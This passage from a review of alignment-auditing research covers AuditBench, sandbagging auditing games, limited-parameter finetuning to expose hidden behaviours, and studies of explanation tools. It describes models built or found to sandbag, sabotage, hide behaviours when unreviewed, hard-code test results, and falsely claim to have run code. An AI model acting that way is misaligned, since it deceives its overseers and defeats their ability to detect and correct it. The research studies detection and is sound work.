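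Misleading output also distracted the investigator from better ideas. With Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of these attempts it used some of its questions to test theories taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. With Petri, successes rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 on the model that defers to users, but fell from 60 to 37 on the animal-welfare model. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have.

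Finally, the investigator could have the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. One model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator also read clear descriptions of a model that grows increasingly enthusiastic, but concluded that the model was sycophantic.

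A stronger investigator than Haiku might make fewer of these mistakes, and so might a person. But this experiment can't show how well people would do with an activation plot or a map of features, because the investigator received everything as text. Software had also filtered the features before the investigator read them. The results are therefore evidence about the information the tools supply, and only indirectly about the displays in programs such as Monitor and Neuronpedia.

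### A fault that nobody had planted

The AuditBench team also found an unplanted fault in its own models. A language model scanned 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for odd behaviour other than the planted kind. In some, the tested model finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply as well.

A more specific check found invented user replies in 2,240 transcripts, all but five of them from models with the stronger form of hiding. In the training data for those models, an average of 11.2% of the examples taught the model to imitate a user's message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst model, the share of answers with an invented user reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and inspection showed that the remaining cases were false alarms.

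The evidence in this case covers whether the fault recurs, when it occurs, what causes it and whether the repair works. The final test used 4,000 answers from each version, but it covered only one model, and half of its 20 prompts came from conversations that had already triggered the fault. The scan was less important than the number of transcripts suggests, because a fifth of them contained the fault. Someone who read 14 at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding it. The scan also flagged several other behaviours that the researchers could not reproduce reliably in about 17,000 further answers.

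### Human investigators and harmless models

People have also searched for planted faults. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which three of four human teams detected a model's hidden aim of exploiting errors in its reward (cited by Sheshadri and colleagues). People can therefore find a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to show whether their success came from their tools, skill or luck. The game also included no harmless models, so it could not measure how often teams would wrongly accuse one.

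*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless, though some of the harmless ones had odd habits. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It read transcripts, partly with Docent, tried different prompts, and used probes, simple classifiers that check activations for signs of deception.

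The team judged one model out of five correctly. It accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and would have cleared one of the two sandbaggers. The probes had pointed to that sandbagger, but they also gave false alarms on harmless habits, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Taylor and colleagues blame the result mainly on transcript reading and prompting, because ordinary oddities looked suspicious to people searching for sandbagging.

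In a second round, the team could also train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct example of a test question was enough to restore its full performance on that test, and this exposed the one sandbagger the team had missed. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still judged only two of the five models correctly, about as many as random guessing would get.

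An easier test had a much better result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a person and an auditing agent two harmless models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic. The person and agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and two harmless models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. An investigator who wrongly accuses three quarters of harmless models would still have about a 6% chance of clearing both.

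Automated investigators had found planted faults before AuditBench. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes one that held hundreds of conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### Training a few of the weights

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turn training into a test that needs no search through prompts, features or charts. They assume that a model with a hidden behaviour will learn to show it openly more easily than a model without one. The developer does the following:

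1. Write a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Train the model on them for 100 steps, changing only a random fraction p of the trainable weights.
3. Have a language model score how strongly the behaviour now appears in answers to new prompts.
4. Repeat with all the trainable weights and compute

   recovered share = score with fraction p / score with all weights

5. Do the same with a comparable model or an unrelated behaviour as a control.

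If p is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, any model learns the behaviour, so the difference appears at values in between.

Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when their standing instructions said that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from harmless versions. After further training of 5% of their weights, each of the five showed its planted behaviour more strongly than its harmless version did, although this training did not include the instructions that trigger it.

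The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the unmodified Qwen3-14B, using training examples that were merely related to the planted behaviour. These models had the transcript training and the stronger form of hiding, the combination on which Haiku did worst. This doesn't show that the new method is better than Haiku's tools, because Haiku had to work out what the behaviour was, while Kane and colleagues started with the right suspicion and chose models that showed their behaviour clearly.

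The test of a natural fault used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The comparison is a little unfair, because safety training presumably discourages drug advice more than false claims about code, and that alone could make drug advice slower to learn. A second test, on Gemma 3 27B, had more neutral controls. Gemma needed fewer weights to learn to express distress than to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence.

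These results are promising, but Kane and colleagues do not measure how often the method misses a behaviour or reports one that isn't there. The method also does not show which prompts trigger the behaviour. The useful fraction varied from 3% to 25% or more, so a developer would have to try several fractions, each with its own controls. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents another method that requires no visual search, which trains models to report the behaviours they have learned.

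### Earlier experiments with image classifiers

Researchers tested explanations on planted faults before they applied the idea to chatbots. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on a misleading clue, such as a tag or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible misleading clues. The table shows the median answer, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

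| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, the explanations made them somewhat less willing to recommend the faulty model, but no group clearly rejected it. The training images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much, so they may only have made people cautious. The only group that rejected the faulty model had been warned and shown the importance of named concepts, and that method requires someone to name the clue in advance.

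In separate measurements on medical and dog images, heat maps also highlighted the planted clue in models that did not rely on it, so a user who trusted the heat maps could have rejected a sound model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may detect unknown clues. But its measure evaluates the explanations themselves, and AuditBench shows that useful information does not always lead an investigator to the right answer.

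Johnson and colleagues' study of people reading dataset slices was more encouraging, but its participants already knew they were looking at errors, whereas people in the 2022 experiment had to decide whether anything was wrong.

### Natural faults may leave different traces

Planted faults can be harder to find than natural ones if the model has been trained to deny them, which developers rarely do with natural faults. They can also be easier to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave traces in its activations even on unrelated prompts. In the AuditBench example, the features about AI governance appeared in response to general questions, and an investigator could notice them because they were out of place.

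*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested activation tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range of results for a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. The input names apparently caused the error, which occurred in only 1 of 30 answers when the researchers' software renamed them "a" and "b".

They collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the behaviour. Opus read the conversation and, in some runs, could also use sparse autoencoder features, an activation oracle, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of the three improved its predictions, even after another model had spent a night trying to improve how Opus used them. They didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

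Karvonen and colleagues think natural faults lack the traces that narrow training leaves. In the randomNum example, the cause is visible in the prompt, but an investigator needs to know that the names led to the error. The tools' output rarely included such a link, and the tool that describes activations gave one for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

This explanation is plausible, but their test and AuditBench also set different tasks. Haiku had to find an unknown behaviour, while Opus was given the behaviour and had to judge a proposed cause. Giving Opus the same prediction task on models with planted faults would show whether the task or the origin of the faults matters. The researchers also barred Opus from changing activations or prompts, since that would have meant running the experiment whose result it had to predict. A developer can do both, and a full investigation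 by changing prompts cost only about $1 to $2.

Activation tools might still help by suggesting causes that nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the tool that describes activations had suggested a cause, including the one in which Claude misreported a calculator's answer. They found that Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. But the people who wrote those descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier.
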